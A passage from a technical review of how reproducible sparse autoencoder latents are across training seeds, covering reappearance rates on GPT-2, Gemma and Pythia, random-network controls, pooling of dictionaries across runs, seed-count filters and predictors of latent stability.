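| Gemma 2-2B, layer 12 | 1.3% | 56.3% | 2.4% | 48.2% |
| Gemma 2-2B, layer 18 | 0.5% | 68.1% | 2.0% | 50.9% |

The figures for layer 7 of GPT-2 with 16,384 latents are 8.0% and 44.7% here, but 9.8% and 52.2% in the comparison of SAE types. The two settings appear to be the same, so differences of a few points elsewhere in the table deserve little weight.

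Unstable latents generally become rarer in later layers of GPT-2 and Gemma. In GPT-2, stable latents were much more likely than unstable ones to have a match in an SAE trained on the next layer.

Dictionary size has no consistent effect. The unstable share fell sharply with size in the early layers of GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, but rose slightly in the later layers of Gemma. The stable share fell in every Gemma layer, so larger Gemma dictionaries have more latents that recur in some runs and not in others. In layer 7 of Pythia-160M, the share rose from 9.6% to 46.8% when the dictionary size doubled, which could be a training failure like the one at k = 256 in Lim and colleagues' experiment.

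### Training for longer

Longer training makes runs agree more, but the gains shrink. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training length from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell early on and then levelled off, reaching about 8% at 10 billion tokens, only about two percentage points lower than at the standard 1 billion. The stable share kept rising, though ever more slowly, so the extra training mostly made latents that already recurred in some runs recur in more of them.

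Short training can make an SAE look much less reproducible than it would eventually become. Among the latents that Lim and colleagues classed as either stable or unstable, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. The reconstruction error does not reveal this problem. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a tiny transformer that had learned a task in arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), but the mean best-match cosine between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. Anyone who stops training when the loss flattens may measure seed dependence too early.

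### Why the Llama figure is so much lower

Paulo and Belrose's 30% for Llama 3 8B is the share of latents that two runs have in common, so the comparable figure for GPT-2 is the average reappearance rate of 75%. The gap is wider than it would be with the 52% of latents that recur in nearly every run.

Some of it comes from the definition, because Paulo and Belrose also require the encoder vectors to match.

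The SAEs also differ in almost every other respect. The Llama SAE has eight times as many latents and is trained on the output of a feedforward block in a much larger model. The type of activation probably isn't the reason, at least on GPT-2, where Paulo and Belrose found more overlap for feedforward outputs than for the residual stream. Dictionary size is a more likely reason. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that two seeds shared 91.8% of latents at 512 latents, 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768, although k also doubled at the last step. But Gerasimov and colleagues found no steady decline between 16,384 and 65,536 latents, so size can't be the whole explanation. Nobody has changed these factors one at a time between the GPT-2 and Llama settings, and neither number is a property of SAEs in general.

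### The same procedure on a random network

High recurrence might have nothing to do with what GPT-2 learned. All the runs used the same text in the same order, and SAE training could itself lead different seeds to the same directions. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by training SAEs with the same settings on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents collapsed and unstable latents dominated, over a wide range of cut-offs for a match.

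Latents from the random network could still get high automatic interpretability scores. This is in line with *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, in which Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised copies of each. Scores for the trained and randomised models were often close, especially for the larger models. They fell to about chance only when Heap and colleagues fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, the vector that represents the token at the input.

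A random network can produce interpretable latents because it passes on structure from its input. If an input x is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which is a sum of equally few directions with the same coefficients. An SAE can then find latents that fire on a particular word, and a language model can easily explain them. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks tend to fire on one or a few tokens, whereas latents from the trained model respond to a wider range of tokens in later layers.

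So it is a little surprising that the latents of the random GPT-2 don't recur. One possible reason is that 16,384 latents are too few to cover GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens, each of which starts with its own unrelated direction in a random network. Each seed may therefore cover or group the tokens differently. If this guess is right, recurrence is low in the random network because there are many equally good solutions, not because the network lacks structure.

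The control shows that the shared text, the shared data order and the SAE's own training aren't enough to make latents recur this often, and that GPT-2 must have been trained too. It also gives researchers a check that interpretability scores don't provide. If a dictionary's latents recur no more often than those of a random network, there is little reason to think the dictionary describes anything the model learned.

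In the abstract for the ICML version, Gerasimov and colleagues go further and recommend stability as a "practical faithfulness filter and null check". The control supports the null check, but it doesn't test the filter, because it compares a trained network with a random one and a filter has to choose between latents of the same trained network. Stable latents could also recur because of the trained embeddings alone. A latent for the word "lock" might recur because training gave that word a distinctive vector at the input, whatever the later layers do with it. One of Heap and colleagues' randomised models keeps the trained embeddings and randomises everything else. Measuring reappearance rates on a GPT-2 randomised in this way would show how many of the stable latents depend on the trained layers.

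## Building one dictionary from the latents that recur

Gerasimov and colleagues also built new SAEs from the latents in their runs. Pooling keeps one copy of each direction, whereas bagging keeps every copy of a latent. It then ranks the directions by reappearance rate and fills a dictionary of ordinary size with the highest-ranked ones.

### The procedure

The source runs are the TopK SAEs from layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents each. The procedure has four steps:

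1. Go through the latents one at a time, starting with all of run 1, then all of run 2, and so on. Keep a latent if its decoder vector has a cosine below 0.7 with every vector kept so far. Otherwise drop it. The kept latents form the pool.
2. Estimate each pooled latent's reappearance rate among the source runs.
3. Pick 16,384 latents from the pool and use them to initialise a new SAE.
4. Tune the new SAE on about 2 million tokens, which is 0.2% of what an original run used.

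Run 1 supplies most of the early pool because few latents within one SAE are near-duplicates. Run 2 adds about a quarter of its latents, roughly 4,100, because the average reappearance rate is 0.75. Later runs add fewer, but each of the first dozen still adds most of its roughly 1,600 unstable latents, which seldom match any already in the pool.

A large pool therefore has a higher share of unstable latents than a single SAE. A stable latent enters the pool once, however many runs found it, while almost every run adds new unstable ones. If all unstable latents had a reappearance rate of 5%, the top of their range, 96 runs would produce about 32,000 different unstable latents, compared with about 8,500 stable ones.

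### Most recurrent, least recurrent and random

Gerasimov and colleagues tried three ways of picking the 16,384 latents: taking those with the highest reappearance rates, taking those with the lowest, and sampling uniformly at random from the pool.

After tuning, the dictionary built from the most recurrent latents explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE that got the same extra training. The dictionary built from the least recurrent latents did much worse, explaining less variance than even an SAE trained from random weights on the same 2 million tokens.

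The random sample ranks between the other two in the main text, but level with the most-recurrent selection in an appendix. Even the lower ranking is a good result, because the random sample contains a smaller share of stable latents than an ordinary SAE. With two source runs, about 8,500 of the 20,500 pooled latents are stable, or 41%, compared with 52% in a single run, and the share falls further with more runs. So a dictionary can lose a good part of its stable latents and still reconstruct about as well after a little tuning, though having almost none makes reconstruction worse.

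The failure of the least-recurrent selection is also weaker evidence than it seems. Many unstable latents respond to word fragments and punctuation, so a dictionary made only of them has few latents for most of what the activations contain. A dictionary made of any other narrow kind of latent might fail in the same way. A fourth selection, made of the pooled latents that fire most often, would be a useful comparison. If it matched the most-recurrent selection, ranking by reappearance rate would have added nothing to reconstruction.

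As the pool of source runs grows, the share of unstable latents in the most-recurrent selection falls, and a modest number of runs is enough to make stable latents dominate. But stable latents alone can't fill the dictionary, because there are only about 8,500 of them for 16,384 places. Nearly half of the places have to go to latents from the middle of the recurrence range. In the example that Gerasimov and colleagues show, the selection includes latents with recurrence rates as low as about 0.3. The cut-off depends on the size of the dictionary, so a dictionary of 8,000 latents could consist of stable ones alone, presumably with worse reconstruction.

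### Benchmark scores

Gerasimov and colleagues ran the most-recurrent SAE and a standard TopK SAE through four of the SAEBench tests:

| | Standard SAE | Most-recurrent SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Concept detection, one latent | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Interpretability | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Bias removal, 20 latents | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 20 latents | 0.107 | 0.090 |

The pooled SAE scores higher on two tests and lower on two, and the scores have no error bars. Its gain in concept detection is 0.017, about half the difference Chanin found necessary to tell two single scores apart on this test, though he measured that on Gemma 2-2B.

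The interpretability gain is easier to believe, because stable latents scored higher than unstable ones in the original runs and this dictionary has more of them. The gain came from leaving out some latents that were hard to interpret, not from making any latent easier to interpret.

Both losses are on tests that remove latents and measure the effect. The drop in bias removal is small compared with the variation between seeds that Gadgil and colleagues found on Pythia-160M. The drop in targeted probe perturbation is larger, at 16% of the standard SAE's score, but Chanin considers that test unreliable. Bagging lost far more on the same test, though the two methods were tested on different models. Bagging's larger loss is probably due to its duplicate latents, which the pooled dictionary doesn't have at the start.

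Pooling gives a more reproducible dictionary that performs about as well as an ordinary one. Unlike bagging and boosting, it doesn't improve reconstruction, which is unsurprising since it adds no latents.

### What tuning undoes

Before tuning, every latent in the most-recurrent selection had a reappearance rate of at least about 0.3, but some fell below that after tuning. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that less recurrent directions can help reconstruction and aren't just random artefacts.

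This can happen because the loss function rewards accurate reconstruction and has no term for recurrence. A dictionary chosen for recurrence has few unstable latents, so whatever those latents would reconstruct in an ordinary run becomes reconstruction error. Gradient descent reduces that error by turning some of the decoder vectors towards it, and a vector that turns far enough no longer matches its counterparts in other runs.

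But some latents could lose their matches without coming to represent anything new. Suppose a latent has a cosine of 0.72 with each of its counterparts, an angle of 44 degrees. The threshold of 0.7 corresponds to 45.6 degrees, so if tuning turns the latent only two degrees away from them, its reappearance rate falls from 1 to 0. Measuring how far each vector turned would show how many of the returning latents are of this kind.

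In either case, the filter applies only to the SAE's weights before tuning. Anyone who wants a dictionary of recurrent latents has to measure the reappearance rates again after tuning, or freeze the decoder and tune only the encoder. The explained variance lost by freezing the decoder would also measure how much the less recurrent directions contribute.

### How many runs a filter needs

Most people who want to filter latents won't have 96 runs. With five runs, the simplest rules are to keep a latent from one run if it has a match in all four others, or in at least three of them.

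Let p be the latent's true reappearance rate. The other runs have independent seeds, so it has a match in all four with probability p⁴. There are four ways to miss exactly one, each with probability p³(1 − p), so the probability of at least three matches is

p⁴ + 4p³(1 − p)

| Reappearance rate | Match in all 4 | At least 3 of 4 | At least 2 of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.996 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
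| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.004 | 0.05 |

Requiring a latent to appear in all four runs discards a third of the latents that recur in 90% of runs. Requiring at least three keeps nearly all of them and still excludes almost every latent that recurs in 10% of runs, but it lets through almost a third of those that recur in 50%.

The number of runs needed depends on which latents the filter has to tell apart. Three other runs are enough to separate latents that recur at a rate of 0.9 from those that recur at 0.1, with less than a 5% error either way, if the filter requires at least two matches. Separating 0.9 from 0.5 with the same error limit takes 13 other runs and at least ten matches. A filter that uses a handful of seeds can therefore remove one-off latents, but it can't reliably sort the large group with intermediate recurrence rates.

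Adding runs makes selection more accurate only if the rule requires a match in a fixed share of runs rather than in all of them. A latent with a match rate of 0.95 counts as stable, but it has only a 0.8% chance of matching in all 95 other runs, so a rule that requires a match in every run eventually rejects almost every latent as runs are added.

How much a filter discards also varies from one SAE to another. Paulo and Belrose found a 30% overlap on Llama 3 8B, so keeping only the shared latents would leave about 39,000 of 131,000. By contrast, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses an SAE with only 15 latents to sort the steps of a model's reasoning into types. Across five seeds, 93.3% of its latents matched between two runs on average, so a filter would discard very few.

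At the other extreme, *PhysSAE* (2026), which trains SAEs on networks that solve physics equations, reports a mean cosine of about 0.35 between matched latents from different seeds. A filter with the usual threshold would probably keep very few of these latents.

### Processing order and the 0.7 threshold

The pool depends on the order in which the procedure processes the latents. For example, three decoder vectors A, B and C might lie in a plane at 0, 40 and 80 degrees. The cosine between neighbouring vectors is 0.77, and between A and C it is 0.17. If A comes first, the procedure keeps A, drops B as a near-duplicate, and keeps C. If B comes first, it keeps only B, which then represents both A and C even though they have little in common.

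The procedure keeps the first copy of each latent it finds, so the order of the runs also determines which copy ends up in the dictionary. Nearly every stable latent already occurs in run 1, so at least half of the finished dictionary is likely to start out as run 1's version of each direction, with that run's quirks. Choosing the most central vector from each group of matches, or averaging the group, would make the dictionary depend less on which run comes first, but would also require a rule for deciding which latents belong to the same group.

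Gerasimov and colleagues use the same threshold, 0.7, to remove near-duplicates and to count reappearances. Lowering it raises the latents' reappearance rates but also merges more latents that may differ in meaning.

Order, threshold and tuning could be tested together directly by splitting the 96 runs in half, building a pooled dictionary from each half, and matching the two dictionaries against each other. If pooling makes an SAE robust to the seed, the two dictionaries should agree much better than two ordinary runs do.

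### Cost

Ten source runs take ten times as much compute as training one SAE, though they can run in parallel. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, identifies this extra compute as the general drawback of aggregating over seeds. It is needed only once, however, because the pooled SAE has as many latents as an ordinary one, whereas a bagged ensemble remains larger whenever it is used.

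Training for ten times as long as usual lowered the share of unstable latents on GPT-2 only slightly, so one long run isn't an equivalent use of the same computation.

### Other ways of keeping what runs agree on

Voting across runs can also apply to conclusions instead of latents. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) train an SAE on a model's unembedding matrix, which has one row per token and turns the final activation into a score for each token. They use the SAE to explain why a model scores one token above another. To compare "bug" with "insect", they take the latents that most favour "bug" and collect the tokens most strongly associated with those latents, then do the same for "insect".

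They trained three such SAEs on Qwen3.5-2B with different seeds, at each of two dictionary sizes. The third run found 72 to 75% of the tokens that the other two both found. A simpler method that looks up the nearest rows of the matrix found 43 to 49% of these tokens, and token groups for unrelated comparisons contained only 1 to 2%.

The latents were much less consistent across runs. In the larger dictionaries, the matched decoder vectors had an average cosine of 0.31 to 0.34, so a filter at 0.7 would have discarded most of them. The complete token groups also varied from run to run, and only a core recurred. Tokens are easier to compare than latents because they are the same in every run, so they need no matching.

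This agreement was weaker when the preprocessing changed. A dictionary that He and colleagues had trained with earlier preprocessing recovered only 36% of the tokens that at least two of the three newer runs had found. The two percentages use slightly different reference sets, but the gap suggests that what seeds agree on can depend on how the SAEs were trained.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* filters across dictionary sizes, counting a latent as persistent if it has a match in every larger dictionary in a series. This kept 59% of latents in a dictionary of 512, 73% in one of 4,096 and 48% in one of 32,768. Training the starting dictionary from another seed changed these shares by at most two percentage points. The persistent latents may not have been the same both times, however, since little more than half of the latents at the largest size matched across seeds.

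In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2025) select latents by usefulness over successive rounds of training. They train an SAE on Gemma 2-2B, estimate how much each latent contributes to next-token prediction, and keep the smallest set that accounts for a fixed share of the total. The encoder vectors of this core carry over into the next round, and everything else is reinitialized. After seven rounds, the core held 197 of about 65,000 latents, and SAEs trained with it did better on several SAEBench tests. But the rounds aren't independent, unlike separate seeds. A core latent starts the next round with its encoder vector already trained, so selecting it again is weaker evidence than finding it in a separate run.

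### Changing the training instead

Pooling is an alternative to methods that make a single run more reproducible, most of which make the SAE worse in some other way. On GPT-2, reweighting the loss (a form of whitening) and adding an L1 penalty both improved stability but lowered explained variance. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, penalised large weights in TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, which raised the share of live latents found in all three seeds from under 2% to about 35%. At k = 40, however, the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 latents alive, so the number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600, and they suspect that most of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, avoid this trade-off with ConSDL, which replaces the encoder with a separate optimisation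 for each activation. Its reconstructions were about as good as those of six SAE types, and the average cosine between matched latents was 17.6% higher than the six types' average, though only 1.9% higher than the best of them. Pooling also kept explained variance close to the baseline while lowering the share of unstable latents. Pooling needs extra runs, while ConSDL trains more slowly. The two haven't been compared on the same activations, so it is unclear which gives more stability for the same amount of computation.

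Choi and colleagues also show why removing duplicates matters when judging stability. On the image model CLIP, ConSDL had a higher average cosine between seeds without its penalty on similar latents than with it (0.85 against 0.78). But the version without the penalty contained 5,564 duplicated vectors, while the full version contained only one. When they removed duplicates, the score without the penalty fell, while the full version's stayed high.

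Another option is to train several SAEs in parallel and reward them for agreeing, as Marks and colleagues do in mutual feature regularization. They reason that features found by several runs are more likely to be real. But the reward makes agreement weaker evidence, because runs that influence each other can agree on a direction that none of them would have found alone. Filtering after independent training avoids this problem.

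## Whether recurring latents are just the frequent ones

*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a common view of recurrence: latents that fire often and have a clear meaning tend to be stable, while rare or context-specific ones vary. The gradient of the reconstruction error shows how large a frequent latent's advantage can be. Suppose a latent has decoder vector d but should have the direction d*. On a token where the latent's value is z, this mistake adds z(d* − d) to the reconstruction error. If nothing else is wrong, the gradient of the squared error with respect to d is 2z²(d − d*), and on tokens where the latent is silent the gradient is zero. The average over all tokens is

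2 f m (d − d*)

where f is the share of tokens on which the latent fires and m is its mean squared value on those tokens. With equal m, a latent that fires on 1% of tokens gets a hundred times the training signal of one that fires on 0.01%. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* also finds that the same decoder error produces a smaller update for a rarer feature, and proposes a training rule that divides the frequency out. Adam, an optimizer common in SAE training, offsets part of the handicap by dividing each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients.

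### Common and rare directions in artificial data

Runs can disagree even when features don't differ in frequency. Song and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data made from 80 equally common true directions. The learned dictionaries matched the true directions with an average cosine of 0.95, but matched each other at only 0.77. With spare latents, several learned vectors can fit the same true direction about equally well, and each run ends up with a different set. With 800 true directions and only 80 latents, the two averages fell to 0.75 and 0.60.

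They then divided the 800 directions into ten clusters of unequal frequency. In one version, the second cluster appeared half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. The number of SAE latents per cluster grew roughly as the cluster's frequency to the power 1.34. By that formula, the most common cluster gets about 36 of the 80 latents and the rarest, which appears a tenth as often, gets about two. The SAE also recovered directions in common clusters more accurately.

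Korznikov and colleagues found the same bias toward frequent directions on their own synthetic data. TopK SAEs recovered nearly all the true directions when they were equally frequent, but when frequencies varied, every type of SAE recovered only the most frequent ones.

The relationship between a latent's frequency and its agreement between runs varied across simulations. Song and colleagues found a positive trend when cluster frequencies fell off gently, but almost none when they fell off steeply. In a larger simulation with 400,000 directions in 50,000 clusters, the trend was weak for dictionaries of 80 or 160 latents and strong for one of 10,000. But that simulation used only 100,000 training examples. At the frequencies they give, a cluster ranked 10,000th would appear about once, which would explain why runs didn't learn its directions reliably.

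### The link between frequency and similarity on Pythia-160M

Song and colleagues also trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and k = 20 on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, using 500 million tokens. They paired the latents of different runs one to one and grouped the pairs by how often they fired:

| Firings per million tokens | Latents | Mean cosine | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.514 | 0.280 |
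| 2.4–54.1 | 2,542 | 0.742 | 0.295 |
| 54.1–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 | 0.209 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 | 0.157 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.964 | 0.087 |

Mean cosine rises steadily with frequency, and the three other SAE types plotted follow the same trend. But cosines vary widely within each band, and differences between bands account for only about 6% of the total variation, as calculated from the table. Narrower bands might raise that figure a little, but most of the variation would still be among latents that fire about equally often.

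Paired latents with higher cosines tend to have more similar meanings. A language model rated the similarity of each pair's explanations from 1 to 10, and the average was 8.3 for pairs with a cosine above 0.58 and 1.7 for pairs below 0.11.

Some of the frequency trend may arise because Song and colleagues plot each pair at the lower of its two latents' frequencies. Suppose half of all latents fire often, half fire rarely, and half of each group recurs, so that frequency has no effect on recurrence. A recurring latent's partner fires about as often as it does, so half of the recurring pairs count as frequent. A latent without a counterpart is paired with an arbitrary leftover latent, and both fire often in only a quarter of these pairs. As a result, 67% of the frequent pairs would be genuine matches, compared with 40% of the infrequent ones.

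Latents that almost never fire get hardly any gradient, so they stay near their random starting directions and can't recur. Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs had many such latents, which pulled down their average. This probably helps explain why they averaged only 0.47 and the TopK SAEs 0.82, the reverse of the order that Gerasimov and colleagues and Paulo and Belrose found. Any test of the frequency hypothesis has to exclude these latents, or it will mostly detect latents that never learned anything.

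### Predicting stability from a single run

Lim and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on the residual stream after layer 3 of Pythia-70M, using three seeds and a billion tokens. They excluded latents that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million test tokens. They counted a latent as stable if it had a match in both of the other runs and unstable if it had a match in neither, and left out latents with a match in just one.

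To predict these labels without training the other runs, they computed six statistics for each latent from its own run and fitted a logistic regression that combines them into one score. They tested it on held-out latents.

They measure success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly drawn stable latent has a higher score than a randomly drawn unstable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three stable latents fire 9, 5 and 2 times, and two unstable ones fire 6 and 1 times. The stable latent fires more often in four of the six pairs, so frequency has an AUROC of 0.67.

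These are the results at k = 64. The last column gives the drop from the full classifier's AUROC when it loses that statistic:

| Statistic | What it measures | AUROC alone | Drop without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor crowding | Mean cosine with the ten nearest latents in the same SAE | 0.816 | 0.032 |
| Reconstruction contribution | Rise in squared error when the latent is set to zero, on tokens where it fires | 0.802 | 0.002 |
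| Mean activation | Average value when it fires | 0.780 | 0.037 |
| Encoder norm | Length of the encoder vector | 0.614 | 0.009 |
| Activation frequency | Share of tokens on which it fires | 0.610 | 0.000 |
| Encoder bias | Offset added to the latent's response | 0.545 | 0.004 |
| All six | | 0.869 | |

Frequency somewhat predicts which latents recur, but the other five statistics predict this just as well without it. Adding frequency to crowding raises the AUROC only from 0.816 to 0.818. Frequency is even less predictive on other models, with an AUROC of 0.571 on Pythia-160M and 0.494 on GPT-2.

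An AUROC can miss a relationship that changes direction, and the one between frequency and stability might. Paulo and Belrose's most frequent latents recurred everywhere, but among latents in general, frequency seemed to fall as similarity rose. Lim and colleagues' next test accounts for this possibility by splitting the latents into ten frequency bands. Crowding predicted stability about equally well across the bands, so something other than frequency must separate stable from unstable latents that fire equally often.

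### Firing often and contributing much

The frequency hypothesis uses only f, but the gradient formula multiplies f by m, the latent's mean squared activation when it fires. Suppose latent A fires on 1% of tokens with a value of 1, and latent B fires on 0.1% with a value of 4. Then f × m is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 for A and 0.001 × 16 = 0.016 for B. B is ten times rarer but gets more training signal, and losing it would raise the average reconstruction error more.

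Lim and colleagues' reconstruction contribution estimates m, because it averages only over tokens on which the latent fires. Removing a latent adds roughly the square of its activation to the error, so contribution and mean activation are closely related. This probably explains why the classifier performs almost as well without contribution when it still has mean activation. Both predict stability far better than frequency does.

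This leaves room for a broader version of the hypothesis, in which runs agree on whatever lowers the training loss most. A stable latent would then be one that reconstruction needs, but not necessarily a real component of the network. The broader version predicts that f × m does better than m alone. Lim and colleagues don't report this product, but their classifier could approximate it, since it uses the logarithms of both frequency and mean activation. The classifier did no worse without frequency, which is some evidence against the broader version, although the encoder's norm and bias may also carry information about frequency. They could settle this by scoring f × m by itself on the data they already have.

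### Which latents the labels cover

With only two other runs to compare, the labels are noisy. A latent with a reappearance rate of 0.5 has a 25% chance of being called stable, a 25% chance of being called unstable and a 50% chance of being left out. Lim and colleagues repeated the test with five seeds and 500 million tokens. Crowding's AUROC was 0.812 with labels from three of those seeds and 0.857 with labels from all five. This suggests the result doesn't depend on having few seeds, but part of the rise may come from an easier test. With four other runs, 88% of latents with a rate of 0.5 are left out, so more of the remaining cases are clear-cut.

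Lim and colleagues also compared three seeds on Pythia-160M, where roughly 15% of all latents fired often enough to qualify but had a match in only one of the two other runs. These latents are the hardest to classify, so the classifier's AUROC overstates how well it would do on a random sample of latents.

The minimum of 100 firings also favours the other statistics over frequency. Over 1.31 million tokens, that is about 76 firings per million. On Song and colleagues' SAEs, the same rule would remove the two rarest bands, where similarity is lowest, and the share of variation that frequency accounts for would fall from about 6% to between 1 and 2%. The two papers are therefore compatible, since frequency matters most for the rarest latents and explains little of the variation among the rest. The rule excludes only 2.7% of Lim and colleagues' latents at k = 64 but 79% at k = 256, so their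 results at k = 256 cover only the remaining 21%.

The shared data order could also hide some of frequency's effect. If a rare pattern appears in the same few batches in every run, each SAE trains on it at the same stage. If the order varied between runs, one SAE might train on the pattern early, while many latents are still unspecialised, and another only after those latents have specialised. Lim and colleagues didn't test this, though they name the shared order as a main limitation.

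### Whether the matches are real

Crowding and the stability label are both computed from cosines between decoder vectors, so one could predict the other because of geometry alone. Lim and colleagues tested this by applying a random rotation to the other run's dictionary, which keeps every angle within that dictionary but destroys its correspondence with the first run. After the rotation, no latent had a match at 0.7, so they labeled the latents with the highest cosines stable, in the same proportion as in the real labels. Crowding predicted these labels with an AUROC of 0.501, about chance.

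The rotation also moves the dictionary's crowded regions away from those of the first run, so it can't rule out that, in the real data, a latent in a crowded region matches a neighbour of its true counterpart. To test that, Lim and colleagues correlated each stable latent's values with those of its match over the test tokens. The median correlation was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match, the nearest latent in the same SAE and a random latent of similar frequency.

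Agreement was highest in the most crowded tenth of latents, at 0.95, against 0.87 in the most isolated tenth. When Lim and colleagues also required a latent to have a correlation of at least 0.5 with its match in both other runs, the classifier's AUROC barely changed, at 0.872. So stable latents in crowded regions appear to have true counterparts. The check covers only stable latents, so it doesn't show whether some unstable ones also have a counterpart that fires on the same tokens but points in a somewhat different direction.

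### Using the predictor on other models

When tested on a second seed's latents, a classifier fitted on the first seed's latents scored within 0.0013 of one fitted on the second's. Transfer to other models depended on how Lim and colleagues scaled the statistics. Before fitting, they subtract each statistic's mean and divide by its standard deviation. On a new model, they can keep Pythia-70M's means and standard deviations or recompute them without stability labels.

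| Tested on | Pythia-70M scaling | Recomputed scaling | Fitted on the model itself | Frequency alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 1 billion tokens | 0.848 | 0.846 | 0.852 | 0.571 |
| Pythia-410M, 500 million tokens | 0.816 | 0.819 | 0.831 | 0.556 |
| GPT-2, 500 million tokens | 0.414 | 0.772 | 0.823 | 0.494 |

On GPT-2, the old scaling gives a ranking worse than chance. Reconstruction contribution varies 142 times as widely on GPT-2 as on Pythia-70M, so it dominates the other five statistics under that scaling. Part of this variation probably comes from the first token of each text, whose activation norm is 34 times the median.

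That doesn't explain why the ranking is reversed, since contribution alone predicts stability well on Pythia-70M. The classifier may have given contribution a negative weight to correct for mean activation, which carries much of the same information. Or contribution may relate to stability differently in GPT-2, where *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that the most important latents recur least until the activations' main direction of variation is removed.

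Recomputing the scaling doesn't help with differences in training length. A classifier fitted to SAEs trained on 50 million tokens scored 0.697 on the same model's SAEs after a billion tokens, and 0.630 with recomputed scaling. To avoid training extra seeds, one can therefore reuse a classifier from a smaller model if it was fitted to SAEs trained for about as long.

### Why crowded latents recur

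Latents with close neighbours recurred more, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected. They thought that every seed would have to find an isolated direction, while each run could divide a crowded region differently.

The first of their two explanations is that crowded regions represent important concepts that take up capacity in every run, while isolated latents may be accidents of the starting weights. They don't test this directly. Among 8,192 random directions in 512 dimensions, a vector's ten nearest neighbours would have an average cosine of only about 0.14, so a latent that had barely moved from its random start would look isolated. It would also fail to recur. Comparing each decoder vector with its starting direction would show how many isolated latents are of this kind. The classifier's AUROC was higher after only 50 million tokens, at 0.937, which fits this account because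 more latents would still be close to their starting points.

The second explanation is based on Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable latents from different runs span much the same subspace. If a whole region of directions recurs, another run is likely to have a vector close enough to count as a match, even if it isn't the same latent. The correlations are evidence against this explanation, because matched latents fire on the same tokens, especially in crowded regions.

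Crowding could also reflect frequency, because an SAE may divide a common subject among many narrow latents that have similar directions but each fire rarely. In Song and colleagues' artificial data, latents went disproportionately to common clusters, though the directions within those clusters weren't especially close. If language models behave this way, recurrence might depend on how often a latent's whole region is active, not on how often the latent itself fires. Comparing latents within frequency bands can't detect this, because the bands use each latent's own frequency. A better test would count the tokens on which a latent or any of its ten nearest neighbours fires, and check whether crowding still predicts stability among latents with similar counts.

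## Subspaces that recur while their latents do not

A latent that rarely reappears in other runs may still lie in a subspace that most runs find. Two runs could therefore find the same subspace without sharing any latents in it.

### One plane, two sets of axes

Suppose run A describes a plane with axes a1 = (1, 0) and a2 = (0, 1), and run B describes it with axes at 45 degrees to A's, b1 = (0.71, 0.71) and b2 = (0.71, −0.71). The point (3, 1) is 3a1 + a2 in run A and 2.83b1 + 1.41b2 in run B. Both descriptions are exact, although the runs share no axes.

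The nearest vectors in this example have a cosine of 0.707, barely above the usual threshold of 0.7 for a match. A latent's value can't be negative, though, so covering the whole plane takes at least three latents. If run A has them at 0, 120 and 240 degrees and run B at 60, 180 and 300, the highest cosine between the runs is 0.5 and no latent has a match.

An SAE isn't always free to rotate its axes like this. If many activations look like (3, 0), run A can represent each with one latent while run B needs two, so a limit on active latents favours run A. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that the only exact symmetries of an SAE are reordering and rescaling its latents, but that the choice of axes can still be approximately free within a group of latents that fire together.

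### The geometry of unstable latents in GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this kind of freedom in their 96 GPT-2 runs, where about a tenth of latents are unstable and half are stable. They began with effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions a set of vectors spreads over. Put the decoder vectors side by side in a matrix and compute its singular values σ_1, σ_2, and so on, which show how far the set extends along each of a series of perpendicular directions. Then

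p_k = σ_k / (σ_1 + σ_2 + …)

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_k log p_k)

Ten equal singular values give an effective rank of 10. Two singular values of 3 and 1 give about 1.75, because the set extends mostly in one direction. Larger sets tend to have a higher effective rank, so Gerasimov and colleagues compared samples of equal size and divided the results by 768, the number of entries in an activation:

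| Reappearance rate | Effective rank / 768 | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1% | 0.587 | 451 |
| At most 5% | 0.649 | 498 |
| At least 95% | 0.808 | 621 |
| At least 99% | 0.804 | 617 |

Unstable latents occupy fewer dimensions than stable ones, but their 450 to 500 dimensions are still well over half of the space and far more than the two dimensions of a plane.

Gerasimov and colleagues then trained a logistic regression to tell unstable latents from all others using only the decoder vector. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged latents that are unstable) and recall (the share of unstable latents that it flags). The score levelled off at about 0.73 for latents that never reappear and 0.67 for those that reappear in at most 10% of runs. If a tenth of latents are unstable, flagging every latent would score 0.18.

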